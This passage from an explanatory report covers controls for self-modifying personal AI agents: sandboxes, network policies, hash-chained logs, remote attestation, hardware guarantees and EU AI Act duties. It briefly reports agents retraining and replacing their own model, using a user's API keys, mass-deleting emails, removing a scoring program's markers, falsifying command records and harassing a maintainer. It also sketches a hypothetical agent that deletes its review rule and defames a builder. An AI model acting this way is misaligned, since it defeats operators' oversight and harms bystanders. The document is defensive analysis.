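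The sandbox can be a container or a virtual machine. A container has its own files and network connections but shares the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which isolates the agent more strongly, because a flaw in a shared kernel could let a program out of its container. But a virtual machine uses more memory, which may be scarce on a computer that is already running a language model. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes a lighter arrangement, in which the agent works in a separate Windows session alongside the user's own.

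An operator who runs a local model can keep it outside the agent's sandbox, so that the agent can send requests to the model but can't open its weights file. This would have prevented Irregular's coding agent from retraining and replacing the model it shared with an application.

### Read-only files

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains that the operator lists the folders an agent can read and those it can also change. The agent can't open any other folder. By default, system folders are read-only, but the agent can write to its working folder and a folder for temporary files. The Linux kernel enforces the list, and changing it requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one.

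These defaults protect the computer better than they protect the agent's instructions. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* shows that SOUL.md is in the writable part of the sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls*, the agent can also edit OpenClaw's configuration unless the operator locks it.

Making SOUL.md read-only may not stop an agent from changing it. On Linux, a program that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and create another with the same name. An operator can prevent this by marking the file as immutable, a setting that only an administrator can remove.

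Locking every file would stop the agent from learning. The operator could lock SOUL.md and AGENTS.md and leave the memory notes writable, but this would not prevent all drift, since memories alone made agents less safe in several experiments.

### Approved destinations and hidden keys

A new OpenShell sandbox blocks all outside connections until the operator allows some. An NVIDIA tutorial demonstrates this with curl, a small program for sending web requests. When curl requests a line of text from GitHub, OpenShell blocks the request and logs the destination, the program and the reason. The operator then adds a rule that lets curl read from GitHub. The same request now succeeds, but an attempt to post a bug report fails because posting uses a different type of web request, which the rule doesn't allow.

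A read-only rule for Yue's email account could have prevented the mass deletion if her email service also used different requests for reading and deleting. The rule would have stopped the agent from deleting messages she wanted to remove, too.

Network rules are less useful when the harm comes from what an agent writes. MJ Rathbun had to post on GitHub to do its job, and a rule that let it post comments would have let it post insulting ones too.

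Agents also need passwords or API keys for the services they use. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. A misconfigured page could let a stranger read every key the agent used.

OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real API key. When the agent sends a request to an approved service, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the key. A program like prime-agent, which found and used its user's other API keys, would not find them inside the sandbox. This protects keys from theft, but an agent with permission to make payments could still make a bad one without seeing the key.

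### Defaults that let things through

Some of the default settings in NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* put keeping the agent running ahead of blocking it:

| Situation | Default | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel can't enforce the file rules | Start the agent anyway and log a serious warning | Refuse to start |
| A rule allows a website but doesn't say what kind of traffic to inspect | Check only the destination and the program | Check each request |
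| OpenShell inspects a request and finds that it breaks a rule | Log the request but let it through | Block it |

NVIDIA recommends only logging violations at first, so that the operator can correct the rules before they interrupt the agent's work. This is sensible for a new policy, but an operator could easily forget to switch to blocking. Logging alone would have recorded the deletion of Yue's emails without preventing it.

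### A new tool and an edit to SOUL.md

Suppose an OpenClaw agent writes itself a skill that summarizes its operator's spending each week from their bank statements. It also proposes adding the line "Send routine reports without asking." to SOUL.md. The operator has locked SOUL.md, so the agent saves its proposed version as a separate file.

The operator first takes a snapshot and gives it a name, such as "before-summary". The snapshot copies the agent's instructions, memory and other saved state to a folder outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA's *Backup and Restore Workspace Files* explains.

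When the skill first runs, OpenShell blocks its connection to the bank. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature, off by default, that lets the agent ask for a new network rule. The agent can read the current policy and draft a rule, but it can't approve the draft. A person can approve or reject it from outside the sandbox. In this case, the draft would let one program read statements from the bank's website. The operator could reject it with a comment such as "limit this to the current account", and the agent could then write a narrower rule.

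The policy prover, a program in the gateway, checks the draft before anyone approves it. It deduces what the new rule would allow without trying out requests. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a network policy is a short list of conditions, much simpler than an arbitrary program. The prover flags risky changes, such as sending a key to a new website. NVIDIA says that any such warning blocks automatic approval, which implies that changes without warnings can take effect without a person's approval. The bank rule would need a person's approval, because the agent would be using the operator's bank login on a new website.

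OpenShell has no equivalent check for SOUL.md. The prover can analyse a network rule but can't predict how an English sentence will change an agent's behaviour. The operator would have to set up a test, and NemoClaw makes this fairly easy because it can restore a snapshot into a second sandbox. The operator could put the proposed SOUL.md there and send both copies of the agent the same requests. One request might ask for the summary to go to a new email address, to see whether the agent still checks first.

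The program that runs this test should be outside both sandboxes, and the second copy should not have access to real email or bank accounts. Small differences between the copies could be due to luck, so the operator would need the same statistical tests that a self-improving agent's gate uses. If the results are good, the operator copies the new file into the original sandbox.

Nobody has approved the skill itself. The agent saved it in a writable folder, so it was ready to use immediately, except for the blocked connection. The network rule applies to the program that makes the connection, so any skill the agent writes later could use the same program to read the bank statements.

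If the agent later emails a summary to the wrong person, the operator can restore the old SOUL.md and memory notes from the "before-summary" snapshot with one command. This would probably leave the bank rule in place, because OpenShell stores its policy separately from the agent's files, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*. The operator would have to remove that rule as well, and neither step would take back the email.

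### Where the log is kept

According to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, OpenShell logs network decisions, when programs start and stop, and changes to the policy. The log would therefore include approval of the bank rule. But NVIDIA's list doesn't include ordinary edits to writable files, so the operator should keep a separate history of SOUL.md.

NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs* warns that the ordinary logs don't last long. The gateway keeps the latest 2,000 lines for each sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts. A single web request can produce two lines, one for the connection and one for the request itself. An agent that made a request every 10 seconds would fill the log in under three hours:

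2,000 lines ÷ 2 lines per request × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours

MJ Rathbun was active for 59 hours, so this log could have lost the events around the attack long before its operator looked.

The supervisor also writes to a new file each day, but keeps only the three most recent. If it runs in a Docker or Podman container, these files disappear when the container stops. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, they are stored on the host computer's disk. Both kinds of log can drop events when the system is busy, and NVIDIA doesn't promise a complete history. An operator who wants to look back over several months has to export the log to another program or machine.

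The agent has no access to the supervisor's log files. This is an improvement on the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one version of the agent removed the markers that the scoring program relied on.

### Hash-chained logs

Someone with access to the main computer could still alter a saved log. A hash chain makes such changes easier to detect. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short fingerprint. Changing even one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can find two texts that have the same one. In a hash-chained log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

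fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Here fₙ is the fingerprint of entry n, H is the hash function, and the plus sign means joining the two pieces of text together. A log of the spending example might look like this, with invented fingerprints that are much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator approved the bank rule | 0000 | 7c1e |
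| 2 | Operator installed the new SOUL.md | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Agent emailed a summary | a94b | 30d2 |

Suppose the operator later wants to blame the agent and changes entry 2 to "Agent installed the new SOUL.md". Entry 2 now has a different fingerprint, perhaps 5f08, but entry 3 still contains the old one, a94b. A program that recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 or reordering the entries would also break the chain.

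The operator could hide the change by recalculating every later fingerprint, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The change could then be detected only if someone else had a copy of the original final fingerprint, 30d2, because the recalculated log would end in a different one. That copy would also reveal whether anyone had cut entries off the end. An operator could email the latest fingerprint to a friend every night, and the friend could later confirm that nobody had changed the log up to that point, without having seen its contents.

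A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the log is complete. If OpenShell dropped an event because it was busy, the chain would still be valid.

NVIDIA's guide to its logs doesn't mention hash chains, but many operators already have Git, the program most programmers use to record changes to code. Git forms a hash chain by including the fingerprint of the previous version in each new one. An operator could use Git to record the history of SOUL.md and keep that history outside the sandbox.

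### Too many requests to review

Approval works only if the operator reads each request. Suppose an agent asks for permission 40 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. The operator would see a harmful request about every 12 days, after approving almost 500 harmless ones, and could easily have stopped reading by then.

NVIDIA acknowledges that an operator who has to approve everything is "babysitting" the agent. In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to turn off approvals for a whole session. They may have grown tired of the requests, or they may have learned to trust the agent.

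Automatic approval of low-risk requests would reduce the number that operators must review, but permissions can still build up. In OpenShell, an approved website stays approved until the operator removes it or recreates the sandbox. After a year of reasonable approvals, the agent might have far more access than the operator would have agreed to on the first day. Recreating the sandbox from time to time and restoring only the agent's files would clear these approvals, and the agent would have to ask again for any it still needed.

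Tools that an agent writes for itself add to the work because they can be harmless separately and harmful together. One skill might read bank statements, and another might post text to a website. With 10 skills, there are 45 possible pairs to consider. With 50, there are 1,225:

pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Limiting what the whole sandbox can reach is more practical than reviewing 1,225 combinations by hand, because the limit applies to every skill, including those the agent hasn't written yet.

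### Useful agents need broad access

A strict limit can also prevent the agent from doing its job. Willison, as quoted by Krebs on Security, warns that an attacker can easily steal private data through an agent that has access to the data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but an email assistant needs all three because it reads private messages, including some from strangers, and sends replies.

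An operator could split the work between two agents, one that reads email and drafts replies but can't send anything, and one that sends only drafts the operator has approved. This is safer but gives up much of the convenience that makes people want an email agent. Permissions work better for narrower jobs. A coding agent, for instance, may need only one project folder and a few websites.

NVIDIA says that existing approaches can reliably provide only two of safety, capability and autonomy. OpenShell eases this trade-off by letting the agent work freely inside its limits, but an agent that needs something outside them still has to wait for a person or do without.

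### The operator can turn everything off

Nobody seems to have published a count of people who run agents with restrictions like these. James Wilson, a technology editor, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it first, though this is one expert's impression. The exposed control pages that O'Reilly found also suggest that many people set up agents carelessly, but they don't show what share of users do.

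Most people may well use few restrictions, since they have to install OpenShell separately and the Windows agent features are off by default. Someone who wants an agent to sort their email may not want to learn about containers first. Restrictions would probably be much more common if agent programs turned them on by default.

Even then, the operator could remove these restrictions. Anyone with administrator rights on the computer can rewrite the policy, approve every request, delete the logs or run the agent without a sandbox. This is reasonable when the restrictions exist to protect the operator, who can decide how much risk to take with their own files. It is less reassuring for other people. For example, MJ Rathbun's virtual machine protected the agent's operator but did not protect Scott Shambaugh.

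Permissions, sandboxes and logs don't help the owner of a hijacked television box, who doesn't know there is an agent to restrict. A website that receives a request from an agent can't determine whether the agent's operator uses a strict policy or none, unless the operator's computer can prove what it is running.

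## Remote attestation and chips that enforce rules

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to another party what software it has loaded. A chip in the computer signs the proof with a secret key that the owner can't read, so the other party doesn't have to take the owner's word for it. For example, a bank might ask for such a proof before it accepts payments from an agent, to check that the agent runs inside a sandbox.

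Attestation works best for software that rarely changes, so it is difficult to apply to self-modifying agents. The hardware best suited to attestation is also mostly in data centres, not in people's homes.

### How attestation works

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) divides attestation between three parties. The attester, such as a home computer, has to prove what it is running. The verifier checks the proof. The relying party, such as a bank, decides whether to deal with the computer, and may also act as the verifier or leave that to a separate company.

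A typical check goes like this:

1. As the computer starts, each program records a hash, or fingerprint, of the next one before starting it. The chain begins with a program in read-only memory and continues through the operating system to the agent's sandbox. A security chip stores the hashes.
2. When the agent asks to make a payment, the verifier sends the computer a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the stored hashes and the random number together.
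4. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The signed report has this form:

report = Sign(secret key, hashes + random number)

Suppose the bank has approved a version of OpenShell with the hash 61d0. (Real hashes are much longer.) If the operator alters OpenShell so that it no longer blocks anything, its hash changes, perhaps to 0b7e, and the bank refuses the payment. The operator can't reuse a report from before the change, because that report contains a different random number. A certificate from the chip's manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

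A valid report proves that a genuine chip held those hashes and signed them after the verifier chose the number. It doesn't prove that the approved software has no flaws or that the agent will behave well. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a computer's state can change immediately after signing, and that the hashes may be much older than the signature. For example, a computer that started on Monday might sign Monday's hashes on Friday. If the agent rewrote SOUL.md on Wednesday, the report would be genuine but out of date.

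### An agent whose hash keeps changing

A verifier that receives only the hash of SOUL.md can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a deleted safety rule, because either edit gives the file a new hash.

Nobody could approve every version in advance. An agent with 20 optional skills has about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations of installed skills, even if it never rewrites one.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to hashes of its prompt, model, tools and memory. Any change would then suspend the credentials until somebody authorised the agent again. But an agent that saved 30 memory notes a day would lose its credentials 30 times a day. Leaving memory out of the hashes would avoid this, but they would then no longer reveal the kind of drift that memories alone caused in several experiments.

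*ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for robots, leaves out even more. A robot's identity hash covers its persona, its policy and the names of its capabilities, but not the code behind each capability. Operators can upgrade the code for "grasp" and keep the same certificate. A similar hash for OpenClaw would change if the agent edited its persona in SOUL.md, but not if it rewrote a skill without renaming it.

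There are three main ways to make attestation work for an agent like this:

| Approach | What an outsider can verify | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid changes | The agent is the approved version | The agent can't learn |
| Approve each version | A reviewer approved this exact version | Someone has to review every edit |
| Attest a fixed gate and its log | Every logged change passed a known test | The test may miss harmful changes |

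### Forbidding changes

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a strict rule. Just before an agent runs, a monitor compares its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with the approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. This could stop an agent from replacing its own model, as Irregular's agent did. But it wouldn't convince an outsider that the agent matches the approved versions, because the system exists only as a simulation and its checks don't produce signed hardware reports.

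Forbidding changes gives outsiders the clearest guarantee, but it removes the main attraction of a self-modifying agent. An operator could avoid this loss by using two agents. One would learn freely and prepare payments, and a second, unchanging agent would check them against fixed limits and send those that pass. The bank would need proof only about the second agent. This would work well for payments, which a program can compare with a limit, but less well for blog posts.

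### Approving each version

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) allows skills to change between sessions. An agent can't alter a skill while using it unless a person approves, and a log records the person's decision and the skill's hashes from before and after the edit. The changed skill needs checking again before the next session.

The operator could approve the edits, but that would do little to reassure a bank or website, because the operator might be careless or dishonest. Independent reviewers would be more convincing but much more expensive. If 100,000 agents each made one edit a day and each edit took 10 minutes to review, the work would require about 2,100 full-time reviewers, who would also have to read strangers' memory notes.

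*Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that attesting an agent again after every change keeps the evidence current but doesn't establish a lasting identity. A website's operator might see a series of approved hashes without knowing that they all belong to the agent the site banned last month.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because two agents can have the same hash. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units of money and produces two modified copies of itself. If each copy inherits the original's permission, together they can spend 200. Restoring an old version from a backup could also restore a budget the agent had already spent.

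One proposal is to keep a ledger outside the agent. Every version gets a new number, even if its files are identical to an earlier version's, and copies have to share the remaining budget. When the ledger's owner cancels an agent's permission, its descendants lose theirs too. An agent can't approve its own new version or have it approved by another program under the same control.

The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including when Zhu and Wang connected it to a modified Darwin Gödel Machine. But it doesn't verify who sent a request, and the approach controls only payments and other actions that pass through it. Zhu and Wang also don't claim that the ledger can show whether a reviewer's judgement was right.

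### Attesting the gate

A third approach is to attest the gate and let the agent change. The gate would be a small program with a fixed hash, running where the agent can't alter it. It would test each proposed edit, install those that passed, and add them to a hash-chained log. The chip would then sign a slightly different report:

report = Sign(secret key, gate's hash + latest log fingerprint + random number)

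The bank would recognise the gate from its hash and could use the log fingerprint to check that nobody had altered the log. If it had saved the fingerprint from the previous visit, it could also check that the new log continues the old one. A bank dealing with the agent for the first time would have no saved fingerprint, so an operator might restore an old copy of the log to hide recent edits. An outside ledger like Zhu and Wang's would help with this.

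Nobody seems to have built exactly this for a self-modifying agent, but Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built something close in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran the agent OpenClaw with a fixed guardrail, a program that checks the agent's answers, in an enclave on Amazon's servers. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine is not meant to be able to read or change. Amazon's system hashed the guardrail before the agent was in the enclave, so the agent's developer could keep the agent private, or change it, without affecting the hash.

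The agent's user could ask for a report that covered the guardrail, the question and the answer. The researchers altered the guardrail in 10 tests, the report in 100 and the answer in another 100, and verification detected the change every time. The protection made answers and checks 25% to 38% slower. It also required a server that cost roughly $138 a month instead of $7.

If an agent can run its own code inside the enclave, it may find a way around the guardrail. This weakness in the design matters especially for self-modifying agents. Jin and colleagues suggest adding only text prompts to the enclave, which would rule out an agent that writes its own tools. The gate could perhaps run those tools in a separate sandbox, but that would make the gate's program more complicated and harder to check for flaws.

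Repeatedly measuring an agent is slow when its model is large. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that measures an agent in layers and hashes only newly added parts. A similar system would not have to reread gigabytes of unchanged model weights after an edit to a short instruction file.

### What passing the gate proves

A report on the gate proves that each logged change passed its test, not that the change was safe. Jin and colleagues make the same point about their guardrails, one of which, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages in their tests. Even with a valid report, an equally unreliable gate for edits would have about a 0.2% chance (0.54¹⁰) of catching all of ten independent unsafe edits.

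Small changes could also add up. Suppose a gate accepts an edit if the agent's score on a safety test falls by no more than one point, to allow for chance variation in scores. After 20 edits, the score could be 20 points lower even though the gate approved each one. Comparing each new version with the original agent would prevent this, but only for behaviour that the test covers.

Outsiders need to inspect the gate's code to know what its hash stands for, but publishing the code also lets a dishonest operator run a private copy and try edits until one passes. Keeping some of the test questions secret would make this harder, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever chose the questions.

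Attestation makes it harder to weaken the gate itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) gives the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, lets a new tool write to files, and then turns off approval for that tool. If the test and the approval rule were part of the attested gate, changing either would change the gate's hash.

The gate must also record what happened, not what the agent reports. The same paper describes an investigation of OpenAI agents in July 2026 that had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones they ran. About 7% of the transcripts that investigators evaluated contained false records, all minor. The investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully altered earlier entries, which is the only kind of tampering that a hash chain reveals.

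Another option is to attest the agent's actions instead of its code. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit the job somebody authorised. An agent could rewrite itself freely as long as it kept to the job. This approach would help most when the job has clear limits, such as using only certain files.

### Who would ask for proof

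Operators can inspect their own computers, so most of the demand for proof would come from the services their agents use. A payment company might want to know what software is spending a customer's money. A code host such as GitHub might want to know whom to contact when an agent bothers volunteers.

An identifier is often more useful for this than attestation. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, just as each Boeing 747 has one. People dealing with the system could use the ID to look up information about it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) calls this information an agent card and suggests adding identifiers to the requests that agents send to tools and services. An identifier could link an action to the agent's user and developer.

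If GitHub had required an ID linked to MJ Rathbun's operator, Scott Shambaugh would have had somewhere to send a complaint. Attestation alone might have shown him only that the agent ran on an ordinary copy of OpenClaw. An ID could be useful even if GitHub kept the operator's name private unless a court ordered its release. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question when IDs should link to the user's identity. It also describes the risk that attackers will use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

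Any such check works only if the service knows it is dealing with an agent. A blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, says that companies may struggle to tell consumers' agents from people, especially when users share their passwords with the agents. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026, the standards body FIDO is looking at credentials that link agents to their users, but this work is at an early stage.

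Services could encourage agents to identify themselves, for example by letting identified agents send more requests. Birkholz and colleagues likewise suggest giving reduced access to computers that can't prove their state, which is less drastic than blocking them. Chan thinks IDs are most justified where AI systems could have a large effect, such as when they make financial transactions or contact people. Banks are probably the easiest place to start because they already verify their customers' identities.

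As part of NIST's work on standards, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project in February that would concentrate on agents inside companies. The first stage would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, but later stages could cover individuals' agents. The proposal received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a 10 November conference talk, which still called the project "planned" (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

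The US government has a similar gap in its own systems. In August, intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified way to establish AI agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

A company that hosts models could also refuse to answer an agent's requests without proof that the agent's harness has an approved gate for edits to instruction files. This rule would apply to hybrid agents on any website, including agents that pose as people. But an operator who disliked the rule could switch to another provider or to a local model.

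An agent that needs none of these services, such as one that sorts files on its operator's disk or publishes on a server the operator controls, avoids all of their checks. Service-side checks would also do little against a model spreading through hijacked devices, since those devices don't require an ID.

### Which home computers could do this

Many home computers already have some hardware for attestation, but very little of it can protect a running language model.

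| Hardware | What it protects | Could a useful model run inside it? |
|---|---|---|
| TPM, a security chip in most recent Windows PCs | Keys and hashes | No; it doesn't run ordinary programs |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | Keys, fingerprints and face data | No; it runs only Apple's software |
| Intel SGX, in some older home processors | Part of a program, typically in 128 MB of memory | Not at a practical speed |
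| Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in server processors | A whole virtual machine | Yes |
| Confidential computing on NVIDIA data-centre cards, starting with the H100 | Data and programs on the card | Yes |
| NVIDIA GeForce gaming cards | No equivalent enclave | No |

Even a small 4 GB model would need about 30 times as much memory as a typical SGX enclave had. Intel has also dropped SGX from its newer home processors. No mainstream home processor or gaming card seems to have an enclave that could hold such a model.

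A small gate might fit in an enclave while the model runs outside it. But the gate would have to test the agent while it runs on that outside model, and the operator could connect a well-behaved model during the test and a different one afterwards. This is less of a problem with a hosted model, because the gate can check that it is connected to the company that hosts it.

A TPM can also attest the whole operating system. The bank would approve a system that runs only a particular model and gate, which even the owner can't change. This might suit a separate computer that does nothing but run an agent. It would be impractical on an ordinary PC, where people install new drivers and programs all the time.

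Operators could instead rent a server with an enclave, as Jin and colleagues did. The server's owner shouldn't be able to read the agent's files, but could still switch the agent off. This would give operators a way to reassure outsiders, but they would lose some of the independence that attracts people to local agents.

Attackers with physical access have defeated several kinds of enclave. This matters more at home than in a data centre, because the person who might want to fake the proof usually owns the computer and can open it.

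### Chips that could refuse to run a model

Attestation only reports what a computer is running. Some researchers want chips that also enforce rules, through flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a powerful AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor. The supervisor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, prove that the chip was keeping to agreed limits, and prevent it from exceeding them. One possible rule would limit how much computation a company could use to train a model.

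In June 2025 the same paper still called FlexHEGs conceptual, and no chipmaker appears to have announced a complete one since. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) aimed for a design that companies could deploy by 2027, in time for large data-centre projects. That date now looks very optimistic for the full design, although simpler features could arrive sooner.

Data-centre chips are a sensible target for rules on the largest models because they have relatively few buyers and a company can't train a leading model on a few old gaming cards. But the personal agents that are hardest to oversee don't need such chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists as a limitation that FlexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI.

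A chip might also be unable to detect most self-modification. Retraining involves different calculations from ordinary use, so a supervisor could perhaps detect it and require permission. But an edit to SOUL.md reaches the chip only as slightly different text in a prompt. To judge the edit, the supervisor would need to interpret the text, and it would then have the same difficulties as any other gate.

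Manufacturers can't add a sealed supervisor to the computers people already own. If they put one in every new gaming card from next year, and 15% of the older cards went out of use each year, 44% of the older cards would still be in use after five years (0.85⁵). Anyone who wanted to avoid the supervisor could buy an older card.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is closer to taking effect but much narrower. It is meant to detect the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow several ways to check where chips are, including inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The company statements are called "attestations", but they are ordinary declarations, not signed hardware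 reports.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The bill would require only a chip's location, so it is far less technically demanding than a FlexHEG.

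In November, lawmakers were considering adding three chip security bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December. As of early December, the Act does not appear to have become law.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, which might give smugglers time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

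Even if the Act passes and works perfectly, it will show where certain chips are but not what they are running. The export requirement also would not cover a gaming card sold and used within the United States.

### Objections to trusted hardware

An attestation report can reveal a lot about a computer and its owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that attackers could use it to find machines with known weaknesses, and that the software on a machine can itself be revealing, for example if it monitors someone's blood pressure. The log of a self-modifying agent could reveal even more, since it might contain notes about a whole family's health or finances.

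The computer could send less than this. Direct anonymous attestation lets a computer prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine machines without revealing which one it is. A gate could also send only the log's fingerprint and store the entries locally. Both measures protect privacy but make it harder to investigate harm done by an agent, because investigators would have to find the operator and obtain the entries.

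Some people object to hardware that keeps secrets from its owner. Attestation depends on this secrecy, since owners who could extract the signing key could forge reports. Supporters can reply that the chip doesn't stop anyone from running the software they want, and that a bank is entitled to choose which computers it deals with. But owners have much less choice if every bank requires the same approved software. Some banking apps already won't run on phones whose owners have replaced the operating system.

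Approved lists could also exclude small developers. A programmer who fixes a fault in a gate creates a version with a new hash, which banks will reject until somebody approves it. Jin and colleagues hope that the community will agree on good open-source guardrails. A small developer could then use one for free and prove that they are using it without revealing their own agent, which might help them compete with better-known companies. This would help developers who can use an existing guardrail, but those trying to build a better one would still have to get it approved.

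The greatest concern is that a few parties would hold too much control. Whoever maintains the approved list, issues the chips' keys or signs their updates could shut out a competitor or, under pressure from a government, a whole class of open-weight models. FlexHEG's designers want hardware that people can trust to have no backdoors, with rules that change only if the appropriate parties authorise it. Requiring several countries to agree could prevent any one country from misusing the system. Someone would still have to decide which countries and companies count as appropriate, and any mistake could be hard to correct once the chips were in use.

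These risks are easier to justify in data centres, where a few companies run the most capable models and can afford lawyers to challenge a bad decision. Extending the controls to home computers would affect millions of people whose agents harm nobody, while operators who wanted to avoid the controls could keep using older machines.

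## What the law asks of developers, operators and websites

Few home computers can prove what an agent is running, so someone harmed by an agent may have to rely on the law. Most AI laws apply to companies that develop large models or use AI in their work. A private person who runs an agent at home has almost no duties under them, though older laws on negligence, defamation and computer misuse still apply.

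Suppose a man in Dublin downloads an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters and connects it to OpenClaw on his own computer. He asks the agent to find a builder for his kitchen and to review the firms it contacts. One night the agent deletes the instruction in SOUL.md to show him each review before posting, and retrains its model on its own past messages. A week later it falsely writes on a review site that a local builder has a conviction for fraud, and she loses several customers.

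### What the model's developer owes

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers). A common estimate is:

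operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the man's model learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so it counts.

Providers normally have to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model as free and open source don't have to write the documentation, inform those companies or appoint a representative. To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights and let anyone use, alter and share the model without paying. Licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users don't qualify.

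These exemptions don't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to have. Developers of those models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. The Commission can also add smaller models to the category. The man's model is at about half the threshold, so its developer would probably have to provide little more than a copyright policy and a summary of training data, neither of which helps the builder.

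The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but kept the open-source exemptions, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments also did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines since August 2026, as its *General FAQ* explains.

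### Retraining on a home computer

The Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, retraining meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Suppose the agent retrained its model on 10 million tokens of old messages:

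| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 27 billion × 30 trillion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| The agent's retraining | 6 × 27 billion × 10 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The agent used a millionth of the computing power set as the threshold. A gaming card running at 50 trillion operations a second would take about 1,000 years to reach that threshold. If the man couldn't find out or estimate how much computing power the original training took, the Commission would use a third of 10²³ operations as the threshold, which the card would take 21 years to reach.

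The Commission set the threshold high to avoid burdening everyone who adapts a model, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it. But computing power is a poor measure of how much an agent's behaviour has changed. Irregular's agent removed a refusal as a side effect of a small retraining job, and an edit to SOUL.md uses no training compute. The Commission's broader test could in principle cover a small but dangerous change to the weights. Its guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

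Even a much larger retraining run would not make the man a provider if he kept the retrained model at home, because a provider has to place the model on the market. If he did become a provider, his duties would cover only the modification. The agent can't be a provider, because the Act limits that role to people and organisations.

The one-third figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not from the Act, so the July amendments did not change it. The Commission doesn't appear to have replaced it since.

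### Agents that must say whose they are

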